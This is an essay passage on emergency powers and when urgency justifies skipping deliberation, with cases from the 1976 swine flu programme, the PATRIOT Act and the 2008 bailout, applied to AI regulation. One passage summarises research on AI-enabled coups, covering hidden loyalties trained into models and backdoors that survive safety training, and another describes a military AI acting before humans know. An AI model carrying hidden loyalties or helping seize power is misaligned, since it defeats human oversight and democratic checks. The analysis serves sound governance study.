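This difference matters more than whether the danger turned out to be real. If swine flu had spread in the fall of 1976, Sencer might have been a hero, but he would still have lost little by deciding separately whether to give the injections. The Covid review would have been just as valuable if the vaccines had failed, because the advisers could have rejected them.

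The delay caused by review can also do harm. Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine nine days before the United States, in weeks when more than 2,000 Americans were dying of Covid every day. An earlier start would have saved some of them, though most would have died anyway because the first doses were few and took weeks to protect anyone. Some people argued that scientists should have deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers to get results sooner. These are good reasons to speed up review, for example by examining data as it arrives, as Britain did, and by booking the public meeting in advance.

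The same distinction applies to AI. When the Interior Department wanted to approve energy projects faster, it cut the time for a full environmental review to about 28 days. It could instead have hired more reviewers and started their studies earlier. Officials who want to test new AI models before release can pay for more evaluators and have them start while a model is still in training.

Money helps only if a shortage of people or equipment is causing the delay. More money would not have shortened the argument in Cambridge, where residents did not trust the laboratories, which were already funded. Eight people with no grants at stake took about four months to settle it.

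## Do emergency powers end, and who keeps them?

The antitrust exemption for the year 2000 repairs ended in July 2001, and Operation Warp Speed dissolved after delivering its vaccines. Emergency powers often last much longer. Entrenchment is when enlarged power persists after the reason for it has gone. It matters to the argument from urgency because people who accept a shortcut usually expect it to be temporary.

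### How an American emergency begins and continues

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after a Senate committee found four old emergencies still in force, the earliest from the 1933 banking crisis. Together they kept about 470 special powers available to the president. Under the act, the president alone declares an emergency, a term it does not define. He must publish the declaration and name the statutes he intends to use. GlyphSignal's *National Emergencies Act* reports that 137 powers are available to him. They range from calling up military reserves to closing radio stations.

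Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. The act originally also let Congress end one by a simple majority vote of both chambers, without the president's signature. But in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can undo an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president may veto. Congress amended the act in 1985 to comply. Ending an emergency against a president's will now takes two-thirds of each chamber, so 34 senators are enough to keep one going.

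In 2019, majorities in both chambers of Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports that he vetoed the resolution and Congress could not override him. Congress did end the Covid emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had planned to end the emergency a month later anyway.

Yearly expiry has not limited emergencies much either, because presidents routinely renew them. The Preamble counts 48 in force, up from 30 in February 2019 (Aftergood, 2019, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*). The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 11 that Trump declared between January 2025 and June 2026. In August he declared another to protect the electricity grid (The White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National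 Emergency*).

On November 14, 1979, while Iran was holding American hostages, Jimmy Carter declared what is now the oldest U.S. national emergency still in effect. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but Little (2025) notes that every president since Carter has renewed the emergency, which is now 47 years old. Zhang (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump renewed, for the 25th year in a row, the emergency declared after the September 11, 2001, attacks. The Brennan Center found that a separate emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, and Trump then continued it as if it had never lapsed.

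These numbers overstate the problem. Most of the emergencies let the government freeze the property of foreign officials, terrorists or drug traffickers, and presidents have ended dozens of them, including those over South Africa in 1991 and Haiti in 1994. The greater danger is that a president will use an emergency for a purpose Congress never considered. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026), the law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many of these powers have become "near-blank checks".

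Courts can still limit what an emergency allows. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the ruling as a decision about what the statute permits, so the emergencies themselves remained in effect. Trump ended the tariffs the same day, after importers had paid them for about a year, and renewed the trade emergency a month later.

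When the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies." Diamond (2026) quotes this warning in *One Emergency After Another* and argues that Trump has used these powers more than any of his predecessors.

### Do emergencies damage democracies?

In the best-known statistical study, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney examined sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016. They measured decline with V-Dem, a database in which more than 3,000 experts rate countries' institutions. The data showed 54 cases of substantial erosion or collapse, as they explain in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). After allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality, they found that democracies were 75% more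 likely to erode under a state of emergency.

That is a relative increase. If a democracy had a hypothetical 2% chance of eroding in an ordinary year, its chance in a year under an emergency would be 3.5%. Most emergencies would still pass without serious decline, but the exceptions can be severe. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, used emergency decrees to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs.

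About nine in ten countries have constitutions with emergency provisions. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of *State of Emergency* by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, finds that 81% of these constitutions let the head of state declare an emergency, up from 59% in 1950. Just over half require somebody else to approve the declaration. Only about 36% both set a time limit and make any extension depend on the legislature. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014.

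In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) also tested whether emergency powers save lives. They scored each constitution on the powers the executive gains in an emergency, such as dissolving parliament, suspending civil rights, taking private property or censoring the press. Then they compared deaths from natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, allowing for the number of people each disaster affected. Stronger powers went with more deaths, the opposite of what they expected. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to expand their power. If they are right, there is less reason to assume that a stronger executive will handle a danger better.

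But none of this research can show that emergencies caused the harm. Governments declare them when something has already gone wrong, and a coup attempt or an economic collapse might have weakened a democracy anyway. A leader who intends to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as part of the plan, and would have found another way without it. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), the first version of the democracy study, compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. It put the increase at 59%, so the size of the effect is also uncertain. Experts may also give a country a lower score partly because its government declared an emergency.

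Natural disasters make a better test because governments don't cause them. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz found that democratic decline was linked to emergencies declared over domestic events that people had caused, but not to those declared over natural disasters. Political emergencies may be easier to abuse, or the political trouble itself may have caused the decline. The finding on disaster deaths has a similar weakness, because countries whose constitutions give the executive sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals and buildings.

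Studies of declared emergencies also leave out leaders who govern by decree without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a series of presidential orders in India under Narendra Modi as amounting to undeclared emergency rule. Most American emergencies, which freeze foreigners' bank accounts, also have little in common with Turkey's. The research gives good reason for caution about emergency powers, but no reliable estimate of how a new emergency would affect the United States.

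### The ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that government grows like a ratchet. Officials take on new powers in a war or depression and give up some of them afterwards, but government stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. Agencies and the businesses that depend on them defend their gains, court precedents remain, and people get used to the new arrangement.

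Emergency powers can outlast the emergency they were written for. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for use in wartime, but Franklin Roosevelt used it in peacetime to close the nation's banks in March 1933. In 1977 Congress tried to restrain such uses by writing a separate statute for peacetime emergencies, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Trump used that statute to impose tariffs in 2025.

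A serious criticism of Higgs is that nobody can observe how large government would have been without the crisis. Governments grew in nearly all rich democracies during the twentieth century, including Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest. Rising incomes and demand for pensions and health care could explain much of the growth. Some emergency growth also reverses almost completely. American federal spending rose from about 10% of the economy in 1940 to more than 40% during the war, then fell to about 11% by 1948. Higgs could answer that he cares more about the government's authority than its budget, but authority is much harder to measure, so his thesis becomes harder to disprove.

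### The PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a more cautious bill, but House leaders replaced it with a different one shortly before the first floor vote. The final version passed the House 357 to 66 on October 24, 2001, and the Senate 98 to 1 the next day. President George W. Bush signed it on October 26. Congress acted in great haste, but its members could have refused to pass the bill, so Congress was not bypassed.

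Because of the haste, legislators attached sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. Sixteen sections of the act were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and gave new expiry dates to the other two. One of those two, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" for terrorism investigations by applying to a special court that meets in secret.

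The National Security Agency had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk since October 2001, on the president's authority alone. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. In May 2006 the secret court accepted the government's argument that section 215 allowed this, an interpretation few people would have guessed from reading the law. The statute required records to be "relevant" to an investigation, and the government argued that the entire collection was relevant because investigators could not find the useful records without all of them.

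Congress then renewed section 215 four times between 2009 and 2011, once inside a defense spending bill. Members of the intelligence committees knew about the program. In some years other members could read a classified summary, but in 2011 the House committee did not share it with the rest of the House. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, could only warn that when Americans learned of the secret interpretation "they will be stunned and they will be angry". They learned of it in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked one of the court's orders.

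In January 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that section 215 had never authorized bulk collection. The section was due to expire on June 1, and the deadline helped reformers because supporters of surveillance needed a new law too. The USA FREEDOM Act, signed on June 2, left the records with the phone companies and required the government to request them with a specific search term, such as a phone number. In March 2020 the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal, Trump threatened a veto, and the expanded power lapsed except for investigations that had already begun.

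According to City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, executive power has only expanded since September 11. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act is an exception because it eventually expired under its sunset clause, though most legislators didn't know what they were renewing until a leak revealed it. Most of the act is still law.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger kind of sunset in "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), which he wrote with terrorist attacks in mind. The president could act alone for about a week. After that the legislature would have to approve the emergency, and approve it again every two months by a larger and larger majority. With every member voting, the American numbers would be:

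| Period | House votes needed | Senate votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| First week | None | None |
| Next two months | 218 | 51 |
| Two months after that | 261 | 60 |
| Two months after that | 305 | 70 |
| Each later two months | 348 | 80 |

Suppose a president declared an emergency over AI with the support of a party holding 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, about what the Democrats won in November. That party could keep the emergency in force for the first two months but would then need votes from its opponents. After about six months, 21 senators could end it, whereas under present law 34 senators can keep an emergency going indefinitely.

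Ackerman also wanted the opposition to control the committees that oversee the emergency, so that the people most likely to object would see the evidence. This would have helped with section 215. The rising majorities alone might not have helped, because frightened or badly informed legislators can easily reach 80%, as the Senate did in 2001.

Ackerman's design has other weaknesses. A determined minority could threaten to end emergency powers during a real emergency unless it got something unrelated in return. A president could declare a new emergency whenever an old one was about to run out. The civil liberties lawyer David Cole objected to the powers the design would allow, including detaining people for weeks without the usual evidence against them. A danger from AI might also last for years, well beyond the time that 80% of legislators would keep voting for special powers. Ackerman could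 reply that Congress should by then have passed an ordinary law, with hearings and amendments, and that his design is partly meant to force it to do so.

A simpler version would end every emergency after a month or two unless Congress voted to continue it. A president would then need a majority to keep an emergency in place, whereas Congress now needs two-thirds to stop one. The same limit would suit the shutdown orders in the Lieu–Moran kill switch bill, which have no expiration date. But any president could veto the change, and few would want to sign it.

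### What happens when fewer people can refuse?

Late one evening in December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within about three hours, 190 legislators had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Korean constitution lets a simple majority do this without the president's consent. But the legislators were able to vote partly because many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders slowly, as the Constitutional Court noted when it removed Yoon from office the following April.

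*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials. A head of state could openly have AI systems built to obey him alone. A company's chief executive could have a hidden loyalty trained into models that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use huge numbers of copies to plan and hack.

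The three researchers recommend training AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, having outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable models so that no one group has exclusive access. Their scenarios depend on AI that can replace people across a government or an army, and nobody has built such AI yet. Hidden loyalties are less speculative, since researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that deliberately planted behavior could survive safety training.

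In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, argued that the main limits on presidents have been practical. Nobody can supervise nearly 3 million federal employees, and those who dislike an order can delay or misread it. Without assuming superintelligence or even AGI, he imagines an AI model, trained on a president's speeches and orders, that checks every government memo against the president's wishes. There was a small precedent in 2025, when the administration's cost-cutting team used an AI model to sort federal workers' replies to an offer to resign.

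Rozenshtein expects emergencies to make this worse. After an attack on the power grid, officials might start monitoring all network traffic, and the monitoring would continue after the crisis had passed. He also claims that emergencies used to end because the crises behind them ended, which is hard to reconcile with the more than 40 continuing emergencies he counts in the same lecture. But his point about officials does not depend on that history. According to an article in Lawfare, officials may refuse an unlawful order because the law protects them from dismissal for refusing, a later president could prosecute them for obeying, and they have their own moral and political views. An AI system could not lose its career or go to prison, so whether it refused would depend on how someone had trained it.

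By April 2026 the federal government listed 3,611 uses of AI, and 1,818 of them were in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Rozenshtein fears the use of AI to replace officials' judgment, but the total does not show how many of the listed uses do this.

Sanders's declaration of an AI emergency in December had no legal force, but a president could make one that did. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make officials comfortable with invoking emergency powers before any emergency has happened. Anyone who believes AI could soon replace officials has an extra reason to share this concern, because the powers would then be harder to take back.

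Dividing control among many people and institutions could be dangerous too. Officials who can obstruct a would-be dictator can also obstruct a lawful policy that voters chose. If hundreds of companies and agencies each had very powerful AI, none of them could easily take over the country, but any of them might lose control of its system or help someone make a pathogen. Bostrom described this problem, and giving everyone access to the most capable models would make it worse.

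How many people can use a system is a separate question from how many must agree to its use, which makes the two worries easier to reconcile. A government could keep a dangerous model in one or two guarded places and still require a court or a committee of legislators to approve certain uses. American nuclear weapons, by contrast, are tightly guarded, but the president can order their use without anyone else's agreement.

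Shared consent takes time, however, and some uses of AI may happen too fast for it. In one of Rozenshtein's scenarios, a military AI system detects an intrusion into the electricity grid, selects a counterattack in less than a second and disrupts the attacker's networks within three minutes. An officer learns of the operation a minute later, and the president learns of it at breakfast. Legislators could not approve such an operation in time, so they would have to decide beforehand what the system may do and insist on seeing the records afterwards.

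## How fast can deliberation go, and when is it right not to wait?

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) states that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes rapidly. Most arguments from urgency assume something similar. Some laws do take that long, but Congress has twice passed enormous rescue packages in under two weeks, and even those few days of debate made a difference.

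### Thirteen days in 2008

On September 15, 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and banks became afraid to lend to one another. Three days later Henry Paulson, the treasury secretary, and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, met the leaders of Congress. Bernanke reportedly told them that if they did nothing, there might be no economy on Monday.

That Saturday, September 20, Paulson's department sent Congress a draft law less than three pages long. The U.S. Treasury's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) would have let the secretary buy mortgages and mortgage-based securities from financial institutions. It limited him to $700 billion "outstanding at any one time", so he could have sold some assets and bought more. The power would have ended after two years, and he would have reported to Congress every six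 months. But no court or agency could have reviewed his decisions, and he could have ignored the usual laws on public contracts. The Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab* described the powers as having "virtually no precedent in U.S. history".

President George W. Bush accepted that members of Congress would differ over details. But according to ThinkAdvisor's *Paulson Plan Hits Turbulence* (2008), he warned them not to insist on anything that would "undermine the effectiveness of the plan". Time reported that they had a 106-page draft within about a week. The House rejected it on September 29 by 228 votes to 205. The Senate passed a revised version on October 1, the House passed it on October 3, and Bush signed it within hours.

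By then a board, a congressional panel and a special inspector general oversaw the rescue (Copeland, 2008, *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act*). Courts could overturn arbitrary decisions. Congress could also block the second half of the money, but in January 2009 the Senate voted 52 to 42 against doing so.

The debate also corrected a mistake in the plan. The Treasury's draft covered only mortgage-related assets, but the final act let the secretary buy any financial instrument if he judged the purchase necessary for stability and consulted the Federal Reserve's chairman. Within two weeks of the signing, Paulson decided to buy shares in banks, which strengthened them faster than buying their bad mortgages would have. The draft he had wanted Congress to pass at once would probably not have allowed him to buy shares.

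The drawback of the wider wording was that it let Bush make loans the Senate had blocked. A bill to lend money to American carmakers failed there on December 11, and eight days later he announced that he would lend it from the bank fund. Haste also made the package more expensive, since the Senate added about $150 billion in unrelated provisions to win votes.

It is hard to say how much harm the two weeks did. The Dow Jones index fell 7% on the day the House rejected the bill, but it fell 18% in the week after the law passed. The Treasury didn't pay out any of the money until October 28, so the four extra days after the rejection probably did little harm.

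Congress was even faster in March 2020. Senate Republicans published their version of the CARES Act, the main Covid relief law, on March 19, and President Trump signed the final version, which cost about $2.2 trillion, on March 27. Senate Democrats had twice blocked the bill, partly because it gave the Treasury a $500 billion fund with little supervision, and they won a special inspector general and a congressional commission to oversee the money. On April 7 Trump removed the official whom a council of inspectors general had picked to lead a wider oversight committee. The speed also made fraud easier. In 2023 the Small Business Administration's inspector general estimated that more than $200 billion in pandemic loans and grants might have gone to fraud, though the agency itself thought the true figure was much lower.

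### How long AI laws take

Nobody has passed an AI law at that speed, but some American states have needed less than a year.

| Law | First version | Final approval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARES Act | March 19, 2020 | March 27, 2020 | 8 days |
| Bank rescue | September 20, 2008 | October 3, 2008 | 13 days |
| California's SB 53 | January 7, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | Under 9 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | About 9 months |
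| EU AI Act | April 21, 2021 | May 21, 2024 | 37 months |

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The nine-month figure excludes an earlier attempt. The legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report influenced SB 53. California took about 20 months, counting from the introduction of SB 1047.

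New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act, a similar law, about three months after its sponsors introduced it. The bill then waited six more months while Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes. Most of the delay came from bargaining with one official, so shorter public hearings would not have removed it.

The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act, but the delay had one benefit. When OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through, the draft barely covered general-purpose models, and legislators still had time to add duties for their developers.

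In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended that Congress spend at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, but the Associated Press found that little came of it. Quicker procedure would not have helped much, because members had not agreed on what to pass.

Newsom stopped waiting for legislation in September 2026. CalMatters reported that, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, he used an executive order to revive parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). His office presented the order as a step toward an AI kill switch (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). In mid-November, it announced the next steps toward mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety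 framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

This order bypasses the legislature less than most orders of its kind, since legislators had debated and passed the original bill and only Newsom's veto had stopped it. But he alone chose which parts to bring back. If he had signed the bill in 2024, or asked for changes he could accept, California would have had two years to prepare before the incidents that alarmed him.

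### Asking the public

Consulting ordinary people doesn't have to take years either. In a citizens' assembly, organizers use a lottery to choose a group that resembles the population. The members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. In Ireland, 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. It took another 13 months for voters to change the constitution as the assembly had recommended.

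New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly on how the government of Snohomish County, Washington, should use AI. Forty residents met over three weekends and spent a total of more than 1,000 hours on the work, or about 25 each. They considered more than 50 proposals and approved 35. The subject was narrower than whether anyone should build superintelligence, but the assembly suggests that people with no special training can get through a lot of material in a few weeks.

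California tried to consult far more people in May 2026, when Governor Newsom opened Engaged California, a state-run program for public deliberation, to every resident. Anyone could answer questions online about AI's effect on work and the economy, and a smaller group would then discuss the ideas live (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). The questionnaire closed on July 2 (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). The themes with the most support included making AI companies accountable for harm and setting rules for safe use (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026).

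The whole exercise took five months, but its reach was modest. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports just over 2,700 participants, roughly one Californian in 14,000. They had volunteered, and the state invited some of these volunteers to the live discussions, according to the Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. People who already worry about AI were probably more likely to sign up.

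The state had also planned to publish the report in September, according to Government Technology, but released it on October 13, more than three weeks after Newsom's order on AI safety. Newsom could argue that he did not need to wait for it, because the consultation had started with a different question, about jobs. Still, he made his biggest AI decision of the season before publishing what the public had told him.

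In *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, Leighninger (2026) finds that well-designed processes often produce thoughtful recommendations that "quietly go nowhere". A California law of September 2026, *AB 2103* (CalMatters, 2026), is meant to prevent this. It requires the office that runs the state's deliberation program to report every year on whether agencies carried out earlier recommendations and whether doing so helped. Outside organizations that fund a deliberation cannot help choose its topic or take part in it. But the state does not have to follow the recommendations, and new deliberations depend on funding from the legislature.

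AI may make such exercises faster. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a trial of an AI mediator in *Science*. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a question about British politics. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members saw the statement predicted to have the most support, criticized it, and received a revised one. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided.

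A preference of 56% is a modest win, and a group can agree and still be wrong. The members exchanged views only through the mediator, which did not check their facts. It would also be unwise to let a model made by Google, or any other AI company, summarize a debate about how to regulate AI companies.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, expect AI to help most with work that now requires trained staff, such as translating, moderating and summarizing thousands of comments. Assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members because this work is expensive. They also warn that models tend to flatter their users and to leave minority views out of summaries. They don't think AI can shorten the deliberation itself, because people need time to understand one another and change their minds.

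Discussion does not always change people's minds. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey people before and after they discuss an issue. In one run by Stanford for California 100, a research project on the state's future, support for banning some home sales to foreign buyers went from 67.1% to 67.3%. If officials could know in advance that a discussion would change opinions so little, they would have much less reason to wait for it, except to give people a say.

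### Deference, protocols and preparation

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made the best-known modern case for letting the executive decide in an emergency, in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that security and liberty often conflict, so somebody has to choose how much of one to give up for the other. In their view, the executive can act quickly and secretly and has the best information. They reason that in an emergency, delay does more harm than usual, and judges and legislators know less than usual about what they are reviewing, so both should defer to the executive more than in normal times. Posner and Vermeule also doubt that officials panic, or that emergency powers usually become permanent.

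They later treated the 2008 rescue as support for their view, because Congress complained for two weeks and then gave Paulson enormous discretion. That describes the result fairly, but Congress also added auditors to the program and gave it the wider power that Paulson soon used, even though Congress had less information than he did.

Stephen Holmes, a political theorist at New York University, replied in a 2009 article that Posner and Vermeule misunderstand emergencies. Hospital emergency room staff follow strict protocols because they have very little time. Before a transfusion, nurses check the patient's identity and blood type aloud, even if the patient is bleeding badly, because tired, frightened people make mistakes and the check takes seconds. Holmes argued that rules help governments avoid mistakes in the same way. For example, an official who has to justify a detention to a judge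 is more likely to notice that he has the wrong man.

A defender of deference can answer that hospitals have treated thousands of bleeding patients, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligent AI. A protocol for a familiar emergency may be useless or harmful in a new one. This is a good objection to detailed rules about what to do. It is much weaker against general rules about how to decide, such as requiring a second person to agree, recording the reasons and setting a date to reconsider, because those rules don't depend on knowing what the danger will be.

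In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry argues that people don't have to choose between thinking and acting quickly, because they can do much of their thinking in advance. A rescuer can perform CPR without stopping to think because other people worked out the steps beforehand and the rescuer practiced them. Scarry wants populations and legislatures to prepare in the same way, so that nobody can use an emergency as an excuse to leave them out of decisions.

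Months before Lehman failed in 2008, two of Treasury Secretary Paulson's aides wrote a plan for a $500 billion rescue. If Congress had examined it that spring, perhaps in a closed session to avoid frightening investors, members could have settled the questions of oversight and share purchases before the crisis. Congress prepared in this way for vaccines when it passed a law on manufacturers' liability in 2005. An AI law could likewise settle now who may order a model shut down, on what evidence and for how long.

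### When is waiting worth it?

A simple formula helps show where these writers disagree. Let *p*₀ be the chance of a wrong decision without deliberation, *p*₁ the chance with it, and *C* the harm a wrong decision would do. On average, deliberation prevents (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *C* of harm.

Waiting also has a cost, because the danger may strike in the meantime. If *h* is the monthly hazard, meaning the rate at which the disaster threatens to happen, the chance of getting through *T* months without it is e^(−*hT*). The chance that it happens is therefore 1 − e^(−*hT*). Let *L* be the loss that acting at once would have prevented. Waiting is the better choice if

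(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *C* > (1 − e^(−*hT*)) × *L*

Suppose a wrong decision and the disaster would be equally bad, so *C* and *L* are both 100. If deliberation cuts the chance of error from 40% to 20%, it lowers the expected loss from error by 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the hazard is 2% a month, six months of delay adds an expected loss from disaster of (1 − e^(−0.12)) × 100, or about 11, so officials should wait. The gain and the loss are equal at a delay of about 11 months. Eighteen months would add a loss of about 30, so officials should decide sooner, even if they make more mistakes.

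Short deliberation can be worthwhile even when the danger is acute. With the same numbers but a hazard of 50% a month, the loss from thirteen days of delay, as in 2008, would be slightly less than 20.

Posner and Vermeule think that in an emergency the hazard is high and outsiders add little, so consulting them reduces the chance of error (*p*₀ − *p*₁) only slightly. Holmes thinks that pressure makes unchecked officials more error-prone, which raises *p*₀ and widens the difference. Scarry wants governments to prepare in advance so that deliberation takes less time (*T*) and they get most of its benefit with little delay.

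An interim measure can also give officials more time. If a temporary limit on the riskiest experiments halves the hazard to 1% a month, officials in the first example can deliberate for about 22 months before waiting becomes too dangerous. The biologists did something like this in 1974, when they halted some experiments until they could meet.

The result changes again if haste itself creates danger. A government that rushes to build powerful AI may frighten a rival into rushing too, or may skip safety tests. Suppose acting now would add 15 percentage points to the chance of the disaster, and deliberation would avoid that increase. The value of waiting then rises from 20 to 35, and the break-even point moves from 11 months to more than 21, so the 18-month delay that looked too long is now worthwhile.

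The rule cannot settle the dispute over superintelligence, because advocates of speed would say the hazard is China's progress, while advocates of a halt would say it is the AI laboratories' progress.

Nobody can measure the inputs with any confidence either. In the first example, the break-even point is about two months if the hazard is 10% a month, and nearly four years if it is 0.5% a month. Well-informed people's estimates of the hazard from AI differ by at least that much.

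A very large *L* leaves little time to deliberate. If the disaster is 100 times as bad as a wrong decision, a hazard of 2% a month justifies only about three days of deliberation. Someone who warns of extinction can therefore make almost any delay look reckless, but that argument assumes that only delay risks extinction. If a hasty decision could also lead to extinction, *C* is as large as *L*, and the break-even point returns to 11 months.

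*T* is also partly a choice, as the emergency laws of 2008 and 2020 show. The rule is based only on results, so it gives no weight to the idea that people should have a say in a decision that affects them even if their say would not improve the decision.

### Six tests for an urgent claim

Because the inputs are so uncertain, it is more useful to ask whether a claimant has made them easy to check and limited the damage if they are wrong. Six tests follow from this.

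1. **Evidence open to outsiders.** People who don't work for the claimant should be able to examine the evidence for the hazard and the loss. If the evidence has to stay secret, a closed committee that includes opponents can examine it.
2. **A stated deadline.** The claimant should say when the danger will arrive or the chance to prevent it will pass, and why. Vaccine makers could do this in 1976, because of the roosters.
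3. **The least departure from procedure.** If a hearing can take place in a week, officials should not cancel it. If only one part of a decision is urgent, the rest should wait.
4. **Review by someone else.** Somebody other than the decision-maker should be able to refuse, or at least to stop the action soon after it starts.
5. **Automatic expiry.** The power should end on a fixed date unless others vote to continue it. Ackerman's rising majorities are a strict version of this.
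6. **No gain to the claimant.** The person who raises the alarm should not get money or power from the remedy.

The table applies the tests to six cases. The grades are judgments, and reasonable people could change several of them.

| Case | Open evidence | Deadline | Least departure | Review | Expiry | No gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb decision, 1950 | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
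| Swine flu vaccination, 1976 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Bank rescue as passed, 2008 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order against state AI laws, 2025 | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Unpublished reviews of AI models, 2026 | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in 2026 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

The bank rescue does best on these tests, though Paulson's original draft would have failed the review test. It only partly passes the deadline test because the banks were in real trouble, but the Monday Bernanke gave as the deadline passed without the collapse he had warned of. The swine flu program fails the least-departure test because officials decided on manufacturing and vaccination together, and it fails the expiry test because they set no point at which to stop.

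President Trump's order against state AI laws scores lowest. He gave no evidence that those laws would make the country lose its lead, and no date by which they would. States can challenge the order in court, so it gets half marks for review.

Officials had a real danger to respond to when they began the unpublished model reviews, and the reviews' poor grades come mostly from how they were set up. The administration could raise several of those grades within weeks, without delaying any review, by naming the companies involved, publishing the legal basis, letting a congressional committee see the classified tests, and setting an end date.

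The Kill Switch Act would require an incident, rather than a date, to trigger the power. That is reasonable because nobody can predict when the danger will arise, but the Act loses half a mark for defining an incident loosely. Its clearest failure is that a shutdown order would have no expiry date, which legislators could fix with one sentence.

Almost nobody fully passes the test of having nothing to gain, because the people who know most about a danger usually work on it, and governments usually ask them to deal with it. A claimant's interest is therefore a reason to insist on the other five tests, especially review, rather than to dismiss the warning.

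True warnings can fail the tests too. When Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, he had no proof of a German bomb project, could not say when a bomb might be ready, and could hardly have published his evidence. But he asked for very little, and Roosevelt could grant it at almost no risk. A request to build the bomb in secret for billions of dollars needed much better evidence. The more power a claimant asks for, the more of these tests the claim should have to pass.
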